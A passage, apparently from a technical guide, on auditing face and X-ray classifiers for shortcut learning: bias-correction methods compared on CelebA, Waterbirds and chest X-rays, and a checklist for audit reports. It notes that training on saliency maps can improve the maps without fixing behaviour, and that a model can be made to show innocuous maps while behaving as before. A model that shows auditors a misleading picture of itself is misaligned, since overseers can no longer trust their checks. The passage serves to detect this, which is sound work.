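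In that test, they trained gender classifiers on 3,000 men and 3,000 women. In one version, 2,000 of the women and none of the men had blond hair. The table shows accuracy on balanced test data after they greyed out the 40% of each training photograph that revealed most about blond hair.

| Training data | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| Biased, with revealing regions greyed out | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
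| Nearly balanced for blond hair | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

Almost half of the narrowing came from the model doing worse on women. Overall accuracy rose by only one percentage point, compared with nine for the nearly balanced data. Adding noise instead of grey patches produced a gap of 0.09 but slightly lowered overall accuracy. The researchers reported only the most successful amount of masking for each method, which makes the results look better. An auditor should check each group's accuracy as well as the gap, because the gap can shrink without accuracy improving for any group.

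*eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez, 2026) trains one classifier for the label and another for the confounder, with a loss term that penalises similarity between the two classifiers' Grad-CAM maps. On Waterbirds, the best version reached a worst-group accuracy of 87.5%, compared with 23.7% for ordinary training. Most of that gain probably came from sampling all the groups equally, which ordinary training did not do. Group DRO, which gives more weight to the groups with the highest error, also sampled the groups equally and reached 86.0% without using maps.

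The penalty makes sense when the bird and the background are in different places, but it could harm a face classifier. The maps for Wearing_Lipstick and Male overlap heavily at the mouth, so reducing that overlap could make the lipstick classifier rely less on the lips.

If a correction method does not train on maps, the maps can still be used to check its results. Sarridis and colleagues trained a gender classifier on data with a deliberate 99% link between women and blond hair, and the hair and eyebrows were prominent in its *FaceX* diagram. They then trained a classifier with FLAC, a bias-mitigation method that does not use maps in its loss, and both regions became much less important. This is a good sign, but they reported no accuracy for either classifier and left open whether the corrected one had other biases.

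### Five corrections with very few photographs

Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods in April 2026 under deliberately difficult conditions. Each CelebA task used 800 photographs for training and 200 for validation, including eight and two, respectively, from the rarest group. In the versions shown below, 98% of smiling faces had a faint watermark, compared with half of the other faces, and 98% of blond people were women, compared with half of the other people. The table gives worst-group accuracy on a much larger test set.

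| Correction | Smiling, with watermark as shortcut | Blond_Hair, with Male as shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 40.6% |
| DFR: retrain the last layer on a balanced subset | 1.5% | 41.8% |
| Group DRO | 42.7% | 43.0% |
| P-ClArC: remove the shortcut's direction from the internal features | 14.3% | 55.8% |
| RR-ClArC: penalise sensitivity to that direction | 65.4% | 66.1% |
| CFKD: add edited photographs | 84.4% | 67.9% |

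CFKD edits a photograph until the classifier's prediction changes. A teacher judges whether the attribute itself has changed. If it hasn't, the edited photograph joins the training set with its original label. In these experiments, the teacher was a network trained on balanced data, used in place of a human expert, which gave CFKD an advantage over the other methods. DFR was at a disadvantage because it reused training photographs that the classifier usually already labelled perfectly.

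The last two figures for Blond_Hair, 66.1% and 67.9%, differ by only three photographs, because the rarest group in that test set had 165. Both methods still failed on about a third of the group.

Choosing a version of the corrected network was also difficult. The rarest group had two validation photographs, so its accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. For P-ClArC on Blond_Hair, the choice of layer mattered more than any other setting, but layer 1 did best in validation while layer 6 did best on the test set.

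Every method except CFKD requires labels for which photographs contain the confounder. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain these labels by clustering the classifier's maps. For Blond_Hair, the clusters often reflected background colour instead of gender, and the researchers could not get usable labels. Background colour may have been another shortcut in their small sample, but they did not test that.

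### Dropping or relabelling the attribute

None of these corrections can fix an attribute whose labels are close to arbitrary, such as High_Cheekbones. The sensible choices are to define the attribute more clearly and relabel the photographs, or to drop it.

Modelling labelling errors can help when they follow a pattern. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) did this for Mouth_Slightly_Open, for which Wu and colleagues had produced cleaner labels. The errors were correlated with Smiling, Blurry and High_Cheekbones. Correcting for one of these achieved part of the possible improvement but did not remove the effects of other correlated features. Similarly, a developer who corrects a lipstick classifier for eye make-up should also check for other possible shortcuts, such as hair and jewellery.

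### When the map has been part of the training

Before a correction, a map that moves from the eyes to the mouth is evidence about the classifier, but once the developer has trained the network to produce that map, the move shows only that the training changed the map. The network may have learned to use the lips, or it may have lowered the penalty in another way.

*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) tested this on chest X-rays. In the training data, 90% of the pneumonia cases came from one camera view, and the test data reversed the link. GradMask penalised gradients outside the regions that experts had marked. ActDiff penalised any change in the network's internal features when the pixels outside the same regions were shuffled. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 means guessing, and the IoU between the expert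 regions and two kinds of map.

| Training | AUROC | IoU, gradient map | IoU, occlusion map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

GradMask produced the best gradient maps, but its classifier did no better than guessing. Its improvement appeared in gradient maps, which it had been trained on, but not in maps the researchers made by covering parts of the image. ActDiff produced the best classifier of the three, although its maps matched the expert regions less well than before. An auditor who ranked these networks by their gradient maps would therefore have chosen GradMask over the best classifier.

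Training on regions sometimes worked. On artificial images with a shortcut in a separate corner, both overlap and accuracy improved. In a second X-ray task, involving enlarged hearts, GradMask raised the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.74 and improved the occlusion maps. Viviano and colleagues caution that their samples were small and that shortcuts can also lie inside the marked region. The second problem is likely on faces, where one mask covers several features.

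The mismatch can also be deliberate: a model can be made to show innocuous maps while behaving as before.

The second audit therefore has to use measures that the developer did not train on. For the lipstick classifier, the auditor can repeat the recolouring test on the old and new networks. If the correction worked, eye make-up should move the new network's logit less than it moved the old one's, while lip colour should still have a clear effect. The correction has failed if eye make-up has as much influence as before, even if the map looks good.

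The other main check is worst-group accuracy, and the groups should include faces with heavy make-up and no lipstick. If the developer used worst-group accuracy to choose between versions of the network, the auditor needs new photographs, because the chosen version may have done well on the old ones by luck. CFKD trains on edited faces, so a network corrected with it should be tested on edits of different faces, preferably made with different software.

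### What an audit report should state

- The model: its exact version and training data, and whether its training used maps, region masks or edited faces.
- The layer that the maps come from, and the size of its grid.
- The map method, including the software and how it handles "no" answers.
- The fill used in removal tests, with results for at least one alternative.
- The baseline for each score, such as a uniform map, a mask from another face or a random order of removal.
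- The number of faces, in total and in each group, including the rarest.
- Every test, with the criterion set beforehand and whether the map or the model passed or failed.
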